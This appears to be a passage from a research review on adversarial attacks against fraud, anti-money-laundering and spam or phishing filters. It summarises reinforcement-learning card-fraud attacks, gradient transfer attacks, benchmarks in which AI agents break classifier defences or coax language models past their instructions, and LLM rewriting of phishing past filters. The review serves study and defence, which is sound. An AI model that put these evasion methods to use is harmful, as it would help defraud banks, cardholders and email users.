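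$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1 - f\left(x_c^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)}, x_u^{(i)}\right)\right], \qquad x_c^{(i)} \sim \pi\left(\cdot \mid x_k^{(i)}\right)$$

The sum counts every attempt, including the early ones. Someone attacking an image classifier can probe it thousands of times before launching one perfected attack, but here each probe is itself an attempted fraud. A thief who experiments too long wastes cards, but settling too early may mean missing a much better pattern. FRAUD-RLA manages this trade-off with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned a reward. For each payment, the program produces a typical value for every feature it controls, a spread around that value, and a measure of how the features vary together. It draws a payment from that distribution, submits it and updates the distribution according to the result.

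Investigators see only the few payments that the detector flags, so a payment that would look absurd to a person can succeed as long as it gets past the automatic checks. This gives the thief an advantage over someone attacking an image classifier, who often has to make the disguised image look normal to a person.

The table shows how often FRAUD-RLA succeeded when much of the payment was out of its control. Unlike FRAUD-RLA, the comparison attack, mimicry, needs a sample of genuine payments because it copies their statistics.

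| Detector and data | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, simulated payments | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, simulated payments | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Random forest, 2013 card payments | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Neural network, 2013 card payments | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

On the simulated payments, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network 81%. Yet one stopped nearly three-quarters of the attacks and the other almost none, a difference that comparing them on past data would not have revealed. Lowd and Meek had similarly found that the spam filter that did better on ordinary mail was easier to beat when attackers had feedback.

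The number of attempts matters because a block stops the card as well as the payment. Against the random forest on simulated payments, 4,000 attempts at a 28% success rate lead to about 2,900 blocks, and the thief has to pay for replacement cards. About 18% of ordinary frauds passed this detector anyway, so the thief gains little for the expense. Against the neural network, only about 60 of the first 300 attempts are blocked, and the other 240 succeed.

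Both sets of payments have weaknesses. The simulator creates frauds from a few predefined patterns, so a detector has less to learn than at a real bank. The features in the 2013 payments have lost their meaning, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief controlled. The thief in the table could set a quarter of the features, some of which a real thief may be unable to set. The simulated thief also learns the outcome immediately, and the detector never changes. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues had named late feedback and changing models among the main obstacles to such an attack, but FRAUD-RLA has not yet been tested with either.

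### Disguises that work on more than one model

A thief with a stand-in needs its weak points to match the bank's. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested this on the 2013 card payments with a standard attack from image recognition, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient gives, for each feature, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's error. The attack moves every feature by the same amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

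$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the model's error on payment $x$ with true label $y$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which the attacker must know. The target was a logistic regression that caught 92% of frauds. With $\epsilon = 2.2$, the attack reduced that to 56%. Fok and colleagues then tested a random forest, which has no gradients to exploit, on the 36 frauds that had escaped detection, and it missed 34.

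That is where the study's headline 94% transfer rate comes from. The rate excludes frauds that the logistic regression still caught after they were disguised. The attack altered roughly 90 frauds, so a little under two-fifths of them are known to have fooled both models. Both models were also trained on the same payments, which makes them more likely to share weak points.

A bigger problem is whether a thief could make these changes. The attack shifted all 30 features, 28 of which combine things like the cardholder's history that a thief mostly cannot change. In the one fraud that Fok and colleagues print in full, 22 of those 28 features shifted by more than their original value. The only two changes with a plain meaning were trivial, making the payment 2.2 seconds later and 2.20 smaller.

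The result is also odd because the catch rate stayed at 56% however large $\epsilon$ became. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, so pushing further in the same direction should keep lowering every fraud's score until all of them pass. One possible explanation is that when the model is practically certain a payment is fraudulent, the computed gradient can round to zero, and the attack then changes nothing. If that happened here, a more careful white-box attack would have done even better, but it would still have needed to change features that no thief controls.

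### Moving money past a transaction monitor

Money launderers control more than card thieves do, because they often own the accounts and can choose how to split a sum, which accounts it passes through and how long to wait. A bank's transaction monitor uses rules and models to flag suspicious patterns, and analysts review its alerts before deciding whether to report the customer.

Govind Nair's article *Simulations in Anti-Money Laundering* (INFORMS, 2024) describes training agents with reinforcement learning to move money between two accounts. An agent trained only to deliver the money set off alerts. Another, also penalized for alerts, learned to deliver it without triggering any. The article doesn't give a success rate, the number of attempts or a description of the rules, so it shows only that the attack can work against some monitor in a simulator.

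The simulated agent found out immediately when it had caused an alert. A real launderer usually doesn't, because many countries forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported. A frozen account is a clear signal, but the freeze may come months later, and the launderer may not know which of many transfers caused it. Training would therefore be far slower, unless the launderer had a good copy of the monitor to practise on.

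Better tests of this kind are now possible. *TransXion* (2026) provides a simulated year of 3,029,170 transactions between 47,526 accounts, in which one transaction in 653 is laundering. A program can propose changes to a cluster of transactions, and a monitor is scored before and after each change. Researchers who share such an environment can at least compare their attacks, which they can't do if each uses a separate private simulator.

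### The same attack under three sets of rules

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attack on the same models and data under three sets of rules to measure how much it matters if an attack produces payments that could not exist.

- In the unconstrained test, the attack can change any feature by up to a fixed amount, and nobody checks whether the resulting record makes sense.
- In the filtered test, the attack runs in the same way, and a checker then throws out the impossible records.
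- In the test with constraints built in, the attack repairs the record after every step, so that it searches among possible records from the start. A stricter version also freezes the features that a real attacker could not change.

Their largest dataset, of loans from the US company Lending Club, shows what a repair involves. The task is to predict default rather than fraud, but applicants have similar reasons to mislead the model. For a loan of size $L$ at monthly interest rate $r$ over $n$ months, the monthly instalment must be:

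$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L \, r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n - 1}$$

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,500 but doesn't change the instalment, the figures no longer match and a simple check would reject the record. An attack with constraints built in also recalculates the instalment as $316, so the figures still match.

The table shows the results for a neural network and a white-box gradient attack. The main figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the model ranks every fraud above every honest record. If the model ranks records at random, the area is about equal to the share of records that are frauds. The number in brackets is how many possible records the attack produced that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

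| Rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Unconstrained | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.075 (0) | 0.005 (0) |
| Filtered afterwards | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.433 (0) | 0.626 (0) |
| Constraints built in | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.440 (17.0) |
| Built in, with frozen features | 0.105 (2,832.3) | 0.412 (4.3) | 0.501 (13.0) |

The unconstrained and filtered tests are each misleading for at least one dataset. All three models look useless in the unconstrained test, but the online-payment model holds up well when the attacker can change only what a real customer could. After filtering, all three look almost unaffected because the filter removes nearly the whole attack. The loan model is in fact easy to fool, which the filtered test didn't show because instalments were handled carelessly in the attack.

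Freezing features increased the number of successes on the loans. With constraints built in, the attack changed about 2,830 predictions, but only 73% of those records satisfied all the rules. With the extra features frozen, it changed about as many, and every record satisfied the rules. The attack worked without changing the frozen features, and changing them had only made some of its records break the rules. On the online payments, the attack did depend on changing those features, and its successes fell from 94 to 4 when they were frozen. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features a model relies on overlap with those an attacker can change. Loan applicants supply much of what the loan model uses, while the online-payment model relies more on data that only the company holds.

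The fourth dataset, the 2013 card payments, served as a control. Its features are anonymous, so there were no rules to enforce, and the unconstrained and filtered results were identical. The scores also varied widely between runs, as expected with only about ten frauds left in each test set after sampling.

The choice of rules also changed which model looked best. Zeng and colleagues tested the neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages those two and a logistic regression against a black-box method called Square Attack. On the online payments, the neural network scored highest in the unconstrained test (0.109) and XGBoost lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost scored highest (0.548) and the neural network lowest (0.432). On the loans, XGBoost came first in the unconstrained test and the ensemble came first after filtering. On the simulated card payments, XGBoost stayed first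 but the other two swapped places. Because filtering removes most of the attack, a bank that chose a model by its filtered score would largely be choosing the one that does best when nobody attacks.

The paper doesn't test Square Attack with constraints built in, so it lacks the fairest ranking of the models. A separate comparison under the strictest rules suggests that the ranking could change again. In that comparison, the ensemble scored 0.030 on the online payments data and the neural network scored 0.412, although the ensemble had beaten the neural network in the filtered test. That gap needs checking, because the paper doesn't explain how a gradient attack dealt with an ensemble that contains decision trees.

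A model can also look robust because the attack was weak. On the 2013 payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, another black-box method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because HopSkipJump normally searches for the smallest change that works, whereas Square Attack has to stay within a fixed limit.

FraudBench's limit on changes is unrealistic, as Zeng and colleagues admit. The attack could move each numerical feature by only a tenth of its standard deviation, while a thief can easily halve the amount of a payment. The attack also couldn't switch a payment from one category to another, because the data store a category as a 1 among 0s. A change of 0.1 is too small to make another category the largest, so the repair restores the original. FraudBench also counts any changed prediction as a success, which could include honest records that the attack pushed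 into the fraud class. The counts are useful for comparing sets of rules, but they don't estimate how many frauds a bank would miss.

### How far the results carry over to a real bank

The best-known objection to this research is the title of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people from industry and could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack. For example, the makers of the phishing pages described in the first section simply cropped, masked or blurred images. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders can neither see a network intrusion detector's weights nor query it freely, and that the most practical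 attacks are blind changes that need no access to the detector.

The objection is strong against treating the transfer study and the gradient-based half of FraudBench as descriptions of what criminals do, but weaker against the other experiments. The Milan attacker lowers the amount until the stand-in no longer flags the transaction, and FRAUD-RLA doesn't need the detector's gradients because it learns from declined payments. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that, in malware detection, an attacker could also replace gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best one. This requires no knowledge of the model but takes more attempts, which are harder to make against a bank than against a stand-in.

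The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence for banks than for many other targets. If a fraud passes the detector and the customer never notices it, nobody records it as an evasion. When a bank discovers one, it has good reasons not to publish the details. Still, some evidence suggests that real card thieves are not very sophisticated. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first used a stolen card. Like the spammers who kept using old tricks, these fraudsters could improve a lot by copying existing methods.

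A bank that underestimates such attackers loses money to the first competent attack, while one that overestimates them may accept a more robust but less accurate detector, and so miss more ordinary frauds or block more honest customers every day.

The most alarming figures, such as the million euros stolen without an alert, depend on an exact copy of the bank's current model. Few criminals will have one, and it would go out of date when the bank next retrained its model. Partial knowledge is easier to get, but it gave no consistent advantage in either of the Milan studies that tested it. A leaked list of features is therefore less worrying than a leaked set of transactions, which an attacker can use to train a stand-in. It is still unknown how similar those transactions must be to the bank's own, because the Milan studies trained their stand-ins on data from the same bank, and the transfer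 study used the same two days of payments.

The Milan attack is fairly realistic for criminals who can infect customers' devices, as those using banking malware already do. They don't need to probe the bank, so late feedback hardly slows them down, and they can see the spending history that a card thief has to guess. But they can't easily infect thousands of victims. An attacker with only stolen cards can operate at larger scale but has to learn from the bank's responses, and no experiment covered here has tested that with realistic delays.

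The choice of detector greatly affected how well both kinds of attacker did. Random forests lost the least to outsiders in Milan and resisted FRAUD-RLA much better than neural networks did. A random forest missed 34 of 36 disguised frauds in the transfer study, but this is a weak counterexample because the attacker could change everything. Using decision trees does not guarantee resistance, since XGBoost also consists of trees and lost four times as much as the random forest in the black-box test in Milan.

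Control over the right features matters, and this finding depends least on what the attacker knows. When FRAUD-RLA could set every feature of the simulated payments, it got 75% of its first 4,000 attempts past the random forest. When it could not change the customer's and terminal's histories, it got 28% past. Against the neural network it reached 97% even without control of those histories, so collecting data that attackers cannot change is not enough if the model gives too much weight to the data they can. A bank can test for this without knowing anything about its attackers by holding fixed the features that a customer cannot set and attacking its own model through the rest.

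## Which parts of an attacker's work can an assistant speed up?

Researchers wrote working attack software for the simulated thieves in the last section. A real criminal has to learn what kind of detector a bank or email provider uses, produce new versions of a blocked event, build a way to test them, and decide from the results what to change. A lack of skill, labour or access can hold up each of these tasks. Skill is knowing how to do the task, labour is the hours it takes, and access is whatever the attacker must get from outside, such as stolen cards, accounts, payment records or the detector's responses. An assistant can supply much of the skill and labour, but it can seldom supply the access.

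### Four tasks and what limits them

The table gives a rough judgement of the main limit on each task for a spammer and for a thief with stolen card numbers.

| Task | Spammer | Card thief |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how the kind of detector works | Skill | Skill |
| Producing variants that keep their purpose | Labour | Access |
| Building a test setup | Skill and labour | Access |
| Reading results and deciding the next change | Labour | Access |

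Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost because models of its type remain a common choice for fraud detection. A thief can therefore make a good guess at what type of model a bank uses, even though the bank keeps it secret. An assistant can explain such a model to a beginner, but it can't provide the bank's weights or threshold.

An assistant can save a spammer most of the work of producing variants of a message. It helps a card thief much less, because changing the amount or time of a payment already takes little work, and neither the thief nor the assistant can see the cardholder's spending history.

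An assistant can now routinely build a test setup around a stand-in for the real detector, which used to take a programmer who knew some machine learning. A spammer can download a free filter and public archives of spam to practise on, but a thief needs payment records that resemble the bank's, which are much harder to get.

An attacker with unlimited queries can find a variant that passes without much difficulty. The attack in *Boundary on the Table* (2025) uses only a model's decisions, and it often succeeded more than 95% of the time against models that work on tabular data, including XGBoost and random forests. Most of these models were only 75% to 82% accurate on ordinary cases. Still, another attack, FRAUD-RLA, did far worse against a random forest when it could not control the customer's history.

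For the fourth task, the attacker has to see the results of its attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much repeated attempts help an AI attacker, though the targets were other AI agents, not fraud detectors. The attacker read the target's earlier replies and changed its approach, while the target started each round with no memory of the last. The attacker succeeded in 0–1% of contests when only the first round counted, and in 7.9–16.8% when it had 15 rounds. The comparison doesn't show whether the attacker learned or just had more chances, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Either way, the attacker needed the later rounds. A spammer can make extra attempts for almost no money, but a card thief may lose a card on each one.

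### How much a faster attacker gains

Suppose a new variant works for $L$ days before the detector catches up, and the next one takes $A$ days to make. If the attacker starts on the next variant only when the current one stops working, each cycle lasts $L + A$ days, and the attacker is undetected for this share of the time:

$$\frac{L}{L+A} = \frac{1}{1 + A/L}$$

The table shows three cases with invented numbers.

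| | $L$ (days) | $A$ (days) | Share of time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker works by hand | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Attacker uses an assistant | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Defender also speeds up | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The share depends only on the ratio of $A$ to $L$. The assistant made the attacker ten times faster, so the defender would also have to become ten times faster, catching each variant within half a day, to bring the share back down to 33%. Further speedups help the attacker less and less. Cutting $A$ from one day to a tenth of a day raises the share only from 83% to 98%.

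An assistant can't shorten the part of $A$ that is waiting. Suppose 6 of the original 10 days were work, and the attacker spent the other 4 buying cards and finding out whether test payments had gone through. If an assistant makes the work ten times faster, $A$ falls to 4.6 days and the share rises to 52%. Even if the work took no time, the share would be only 56%. A spammer who sends test messages to a free account waits minutes for the result, so the reduction in $A$ is much closer to the full factor of ten.

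The formula also assumes that the attacker never works ahead. An attacker who makes the next variant while the current one is still getting through has no gap if $A$ is no longer than $L$. In the last row of the table, the share would then be 100% instead of 50%. This works only if the prepared variants differ enough from the one in use. If they are mostly rewordings of the same message, a detector that learns to recognise one may already recognise the rest by the time the attacker sends them.

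Time undetected isn't the same as profit. A thief whose payments would all pass but who has run out of cards earns nothing.

### GPT-4 and the AI-Guardian defence

The most direct evidence on how much AI models can shorten $A$ comes from research on image classifiers. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an early case, in which Carlini, a security researcher at Google DeepMind, had GPT-4 write an attack on a defence that had just appeared at a leading security conference.

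AI-Guardian protects an image classifier with a secret that has three parts: a mask that marks certain pixels in every incoming image, a pattern that the system pastes over those pixels, and a shuffled list of labels. With the labels shuffled, the classifier might answer "7" for an altered picture of a 3, and the system then translates the answer back. The defender can publish the classifier. Attackers can find images that fool it, but these are not supposed to work on the protected version unless the attacker knows the secret.

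Carlini's attack recovered all three parts perfectly in every trial, with 100 models tested for each part. The attacker can find the mask by changing one pixel at a time, because changing a pixel that the system pastes over doesn't affect its output. This took 785 queries for the small pictures of handwritten digits in the test. The attacker could work out the shuffled labels from the published classifier alone, then search for the pattern that best reproduced the protected system's scores. AI-Guardian's developers had claimed that it withstood 98% of attacks, but it withstood only 8% of attempts using Carlini's attack.

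GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, sometimes from ambiguous instructions and faster than Carlini could have, but Carlini supplied the ideas. He chose AI-Guardian partly because its weakness was obvious to him, and he fixed some bugs himself when that was quicker than explaining them. GPT-4 therefore saved an expert some work, though perhaps not much, since he says breaking a published defence typically takes only a few hours. The attack also needed the protected system to return a detailed score for every possible label, whereas a card thief sees only whether a payment went through.

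### AutoAdvExBench

Two years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do such work without an expert directing each attack. It used 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 24 are textbook cases from a self-study course, whose code Google researchers had rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The other 51 use either the code researchers originally released or code that others wrote to reproduce their work. To find these, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code. Most of that code would not run even after hours of effort, and the 51 defences come from the 46 papers whose code they could get to work.

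The agent can have the paper, the source code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images. It may change each image only slightly, and succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. There is no limit on failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues gave these success rates in the version they presented at a conference later in 2025:

| Attacker | Textbook defences | Real-code defences |
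|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the textbook cases, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. A test that used only textbook cases would have overstated what both models could do and missed most of the progress between them. For an attacker who can run several agents and keep whatever works, the ensemble's 37% is the more relevant figure.

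An earlier version of the study recorded where the agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues had split the attack into four steps, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed for fewer and fewer of the 51 real-code defences:

1. Run the defence on an image and get back a probability for each label (31 defences).
2. Rewrite it so that software can compute gradients (22).
3. Change the images by a single step along the gradient, to check that it leads somewhere useful (13).
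4. Repeat this in many small steps until the classifier fails (11).

Twenty of the 40 failures came before the attack had begun, because the agent couldn't get someone else's messy research code into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. These are failures of ordinary programming, the area where later models have improved most. The failures at the second and third steps look more like gaps in research skill. Some may have been avoidable, since Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks without gradients can often break such defences, and their agent followed a recipe built around gradients.

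The researchers had to devise that recipe themselves. General-purpose coding agents built for other benchmarks broke none of the defences, and attacks succeeded only after the researchers designed an agent for the task. That agent cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Attacking all 75 defences took it 24 to 56 hours on one machine, an average of less than 45 minutes each, including failures. Even an expert who could break most of the defences by hand would therefore have good reason to try an agent first.

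Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models. The researchers' public record of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A current model would very probably score much higher than 30%, because much of the difficulty was in handling code. In March 2026, researchers reported that a coding agent had designed more effective algorithms for attacking language models than those already published.

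The benchmark is a better guide to how well agents can program an attack than to how well they could evade a bank's fraud detector. The agent had the defence's code and a working copy, which it could test without limit. A bank's detector is hidden, and its decisions depend partly on records that an outsider can't change. However, the benchmark is harder than the real task in one respect, because researchers designed all 75 defences to withstand this kind of attack, while many fraud detectors were only trained to recognise past fraud.

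### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

A second benchmark, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), tested twelve models on 70 security puzzles in which the target is an AI system that the model can query but not inspect. The model gets a description of the goal and some starter code, then writes and runs its own programs. It has up to 100 steps to obtain a secret string that proves success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 of the 70 puzzles at least once in ten runs and succeeding in 47% of all its runs.

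Much of that score has little to do with fraud detection, because the largest group of puzzles involves talking a language model into breaking its instructions. Only two puzzles required evading a classifier that works on data other than images or sound. Claude solved one of them in all ten runs, and no model ever solved the other. One easy puzzle required extracting a hidden model through queries, and several models solved it every time. An agent can therefore sometimes carry out the whole process against a hidden target, but three puzzles are too few to estimate how often.

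Dawson and colleagues report that the models solved puzzles in minutes that took people hours or days, and were over 5,000 times faster on some hard ones. The models were surely faster, but probably not by a factor of thousands, because the human times presumably run from when someone opened a puzzle to when they finished it, including nights, weekends and weeks of doing something else. The average human time for one puzzle was 2,440 hours, or more than 100 days, which can hardly be time spent working. For another puzzle, which 82% of the people who tried it solved, the average was 42 hours, compared with about a minute for most models.

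The puzzles also limited how quickly an agent could send queries, as many real services do. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into this limit in 38% of its runs and had an average of nearly 20 queries refused per run, yet it solved more puzzles than any model except Claude. Software can easily wait, so a speed limit alone does little to deter it. The puzzles also didn't penalize wrong answers. Claude submitted an average of about 14 per run, and 648 in one run. But an agent that worked this way with stolen cards could use up a large batch before it learned anything useful.

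### What people on cybercrime forums report

Benchmarks measure what a model can do when researchers set it up well. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) examines what criminals gain in practice. For the study, Hughes, Collier and Thomas collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from cybercrime forums, from November 2022 to December 2025, and closely read about 3,200 of them. They later added a sample that runs to July 2026.

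People who could already program said that assistants saved them time on routine coding. Beginners got much less out of them, because they didn't know what to ask for and couldn't tell which part of the code was broken. Use of Claude for programming spread quickly on the forums from January 2026, but newcomers kept complaining that they couldn't produce anything useful with it. On this evidence, assistants have so far been more reliable at saving skilled people time than at making up for a lack of skill. Beginners could already work around their lack of skill by getting ready-made scripts from other criminals, and many still preferred to do that.

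Hughes and colleagues found clearer signs of AI adoption among people who were already trying to hide automation from online platforms, such as those running networks of fake accounts. They used AI to make automated activity look more varied and human, which meant producing variants of an account's behaviour as well as its messages. This still took a lot of manual work.

These discussions come from forums anyone can join, so they may not include professional groups. Someone with a profitable method also has good reason to keep quiet. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, too. The researchers argue that major gains would still have left traces, such as a market in new tools, and they found no such market.

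Talk of phone farms and residential proxies increased noticeably in 2026. A phone farm is a set of real phones operated by software, and a residential proxy routes traffic through somebody's home internet connection. Forum members use them to get around platforms' restrictions on devices. Hughes and colleagues think the wave of interest in AI contributed substantially to their popularity. An assistant can write the software that runs a thousand accounts, but the operator still has to pay for phones and connections that a platform will accept as belonging to a thousand different people.

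## Does AI rewriting get spam, phishing and scam text past filters?

AI rewriting often gets spam, phishing and scam text past filters that check only the words, but much less often past filters that also check who sent a message and where its links lead. Published success rates range from under 10% to 96%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers set up their tests. Most of the tests used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they show what cheap rewriting could do at that time.

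### What rewriting changes

A naive Bayes filter scores the text of a message $x$ by adding up a weight for each word $w$:

$$s_{\text{text}}(x) = \sum_{w \in x} \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{spam})}{P(w \mid \text{honest})}$$

An assistant can replace nearly every word that counts toward this score and still make the reader the same offer. The loan advert in the first section scored 4.5 against a threshold of 3.0. Suppose an assistant rewrites it in ordinary office language and the new version scores 1.0, which passes easily. If the filter also adds 2.5 points because the link leads to a week-old domain and the sender has no history, the original scores 7.0 and the rewritten advert 3.5, so the filter catches both.

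Large email providers check more than the wording of a message. According to *Profiler* (2022), Gmail compares the links in an email with ones Google has already flagged, checks attachments and identifies senders that fail authentication, while Outlook warns users about suspicious domains in sender addresses. Providers can also look at how many messages an account sends and how many recipients complain. Rewriting helps a spammer slightly, because a provider can't spot a campaign by its identical copies if every copy is worded differently, but it doesn't change how many messages are sent or how old the sender's domain is.

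*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that phishing emails written by commercial models overlapped more with legitimate emails, in wording and context, than older phishing emails did. Some of the difference may come from the age of the older emails, which include a collection dated 2005.

### SpamAssassin with and without headers

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) is the clearest test of how much the rest of the email matters. Josten and Weis ran about 2,400 old spam emails from SpamAssassin's public archive through the SpamAssassin filter twice, once with nearly all their original headers (the technical lines that record details such as the sender and route) and once with only a basic set. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the emails that the filter had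 caught. For comparison, they also replaced suspicious words one at a time from a list of more than 750.

| | Original headers | Basic headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam that passed unmodified | 38.3% | 91.0% |
| Caught spam that passed after word replacement | 0.4% | 0% |
| Caught spam that passed after rewriting | 9.4% | 73.7% |
| All spam that passed, unmodified or rewritten | 42.8% | 95.8% |

Rewriting worked far better than replacing single words, as Graham had expected in 2003. But the 73.7% covers only 137 emails. Without headers, SpamAssassin caught very little spam even before rewriting, and what it did catch, it caught because of the text, which GPT-3.5 then changed. Josten and Weis also give 95.8% as their method's success rate, but 91% of the spam had passed before rewriting. With the original headers in place, rewriting raised the share that passed by less than five percentage points.

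The filter was also weak. Josten and Weis used SpamAssassin's default configuration and mention no training, but its Bayesian component starts scoring only after it has learned from at least 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. They may therefore have tested mostly the filter's hand-written rules. The emails were about 20 years old, and the previous sections showed how quickly such rules and the spam they target stop matching.

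The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email. GPT-3.5 refused about a fifth of the requests and GPT-4o refused nearly 95%, but refusals depend heavily on the request's wording. GPT-4o did similar work in several of the experiments below.

### Why Gmail did well in one test and badly in another

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) sent 600 phishing emails from a public archive to Gmail and other filters, then sent versions that GPT-4o had rewritten. The model could change only the subject and body. For one set of rewrites it had only instructions, and for the other it also had three examples of successful rewriting. The table shows how many of the 600 each filter missed.

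| Filter | Original | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |

Proofpoint is a commercial filter for organisations, and the last three are simple classifiers the researchers trained on text. Gmail missed 2% of the originals and nearly 20% of the emails rewritten with examples. The examples made little difference on a second set of 400 advance-fee scams, where Gmail missed 4 originals, 49 emails rewritten from instructions and 51 rewritten with examples.

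In *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025), Opara, Modesti and Golightly sent 63 phishing emails that GPT-4o had written from scratch. Gmail let 86% through, Outlook 96% and Yahoo about 10%, according to Teesside University's summary of the study.

Gmail missed at most 20% of AI-written phishing in one test and 86% in the other. GPT-4o was available to everyone in both years, so the gap more likely comes from the other information Gmail had than from the quality of the writing. The archive emails had been public for years, so Gmail may have recognised the originals, and the rewritten versions kept the old sender details. Teesside's emails were new. According to the university's summary, AI-generated phishing also often leaves out suspicious links. Without a link, a filter has little to check except the text and the sender.

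The sending account could matter just as much. A few dozen messages from a handful of accounts don't look like a phishing campaign, because nobody reports them and the provider never sees the same link arrive in thousands of inboxes. But new accounts can also make a filter more likely to flag a message. Gmail sent 27 of Afane and colleagues' 600 legitimate emails (4.5%) to spam, far more than most people would tolerate. Something about the test other than the emails' wording probably triggered the filter. Neither team reports comparing new accounts with established ones.

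Afane and colleagues also sent the unmodified emails, so their test shows that rewriting made a difference. The Teesside summary mentions no human-written phishing sent in the same way. Without that comparison, Gmail might have delivered 86% of any 63 new emails from those accounts.

The Yahoo result shows why tests need legitimate emails as controls. Yahoo caught 90% of the phishing, but it also flagged 58–66% of legitimate emails written by AI, so it flagged phishing only about one and a half times as often as legitimate mail. A provider that flagged all its legitimate mail at that rate would lose its users, so Yahoo may have been reacting to the accounts or to AI-like prose.

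### Classifiers that learned from old text

Some of the worst failures occurred when researchers tested filters on text very different from their training data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six neural networks trained on a collection of spam and Enron employees' emails from the early 2000s. All six were at least 97% accurate on ordinary test emails from the same collection. Replacing suspicious words with synonyms lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. On 1,000 new emails written by GPT-3.5, half of them spam, accuracy fell to between 32% and 46% for five of the networks.

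Random guessing would score 50%. The sixth network, DistilBERT, had trained on a large body of general text before it trained on spam, and it scored 71%. The worst network misclassified 678 emails. Only 500 were spam, so it must have flagged at least 178 legitimate ones. It had trouble with GPT-3.5's writing in general, including invitations to team-building events. The test also can't show whether rewriting a particular spam email would get it past a filter, because GPT-3.5 wrote new emails instead of rewriting existing spam.

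*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025, revised 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier project called E-PhishGEN, in which simple classifiers trained on old email collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on emails written entirely by a language model. These figures are a concern for a company that trained a filter on a public archive years ago and never updated it, but they are less relevant to a provider that constantly retrains on its users' reports.

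An attacker's wording matters more in phone scams, because a filter that reads only a transcript has no links or headers to examine. In *Talking Like a Phisher*, Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025) built ten classifiers using transcripts of 609 real Korean scam calls and 609 ordinary conversations. They had four commercial models reword the scammer's lines and add harmless small talk, which dilutes the suspicious words much as good-word attacks did in spam. On a sample of the calls, average accuracy fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-4o mini, 7 with Gemini 2.0, 16 with GPT-4o and 34 with Qwen2.5. The Qwen2.5 figure overstates how well it disguised the scams, because its rewrites often went off topic and no longer conveyed the scam.

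GPT-4o then rewrote all 609 scam calls for less than a cent each. The classifiers caught 81% of the rewritten calls on average, ranging from 65% for gradient boosting to 96% for a random forest. Li and colleagues compare this with 98% accuracy before the attack, but that figure comes from a test set of both scams and ordinary conversations. The 81% comes from scams alone, and many of the original calls were in the classifiers' training data. A fairer baseline would be the share of the same calls that each classifier caught before rewriting. The random forest's result is consistent with its good performance against simulated card thieves, but a filter that tended to label everything a scam would also have scored well on this test.

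### Language models as filters

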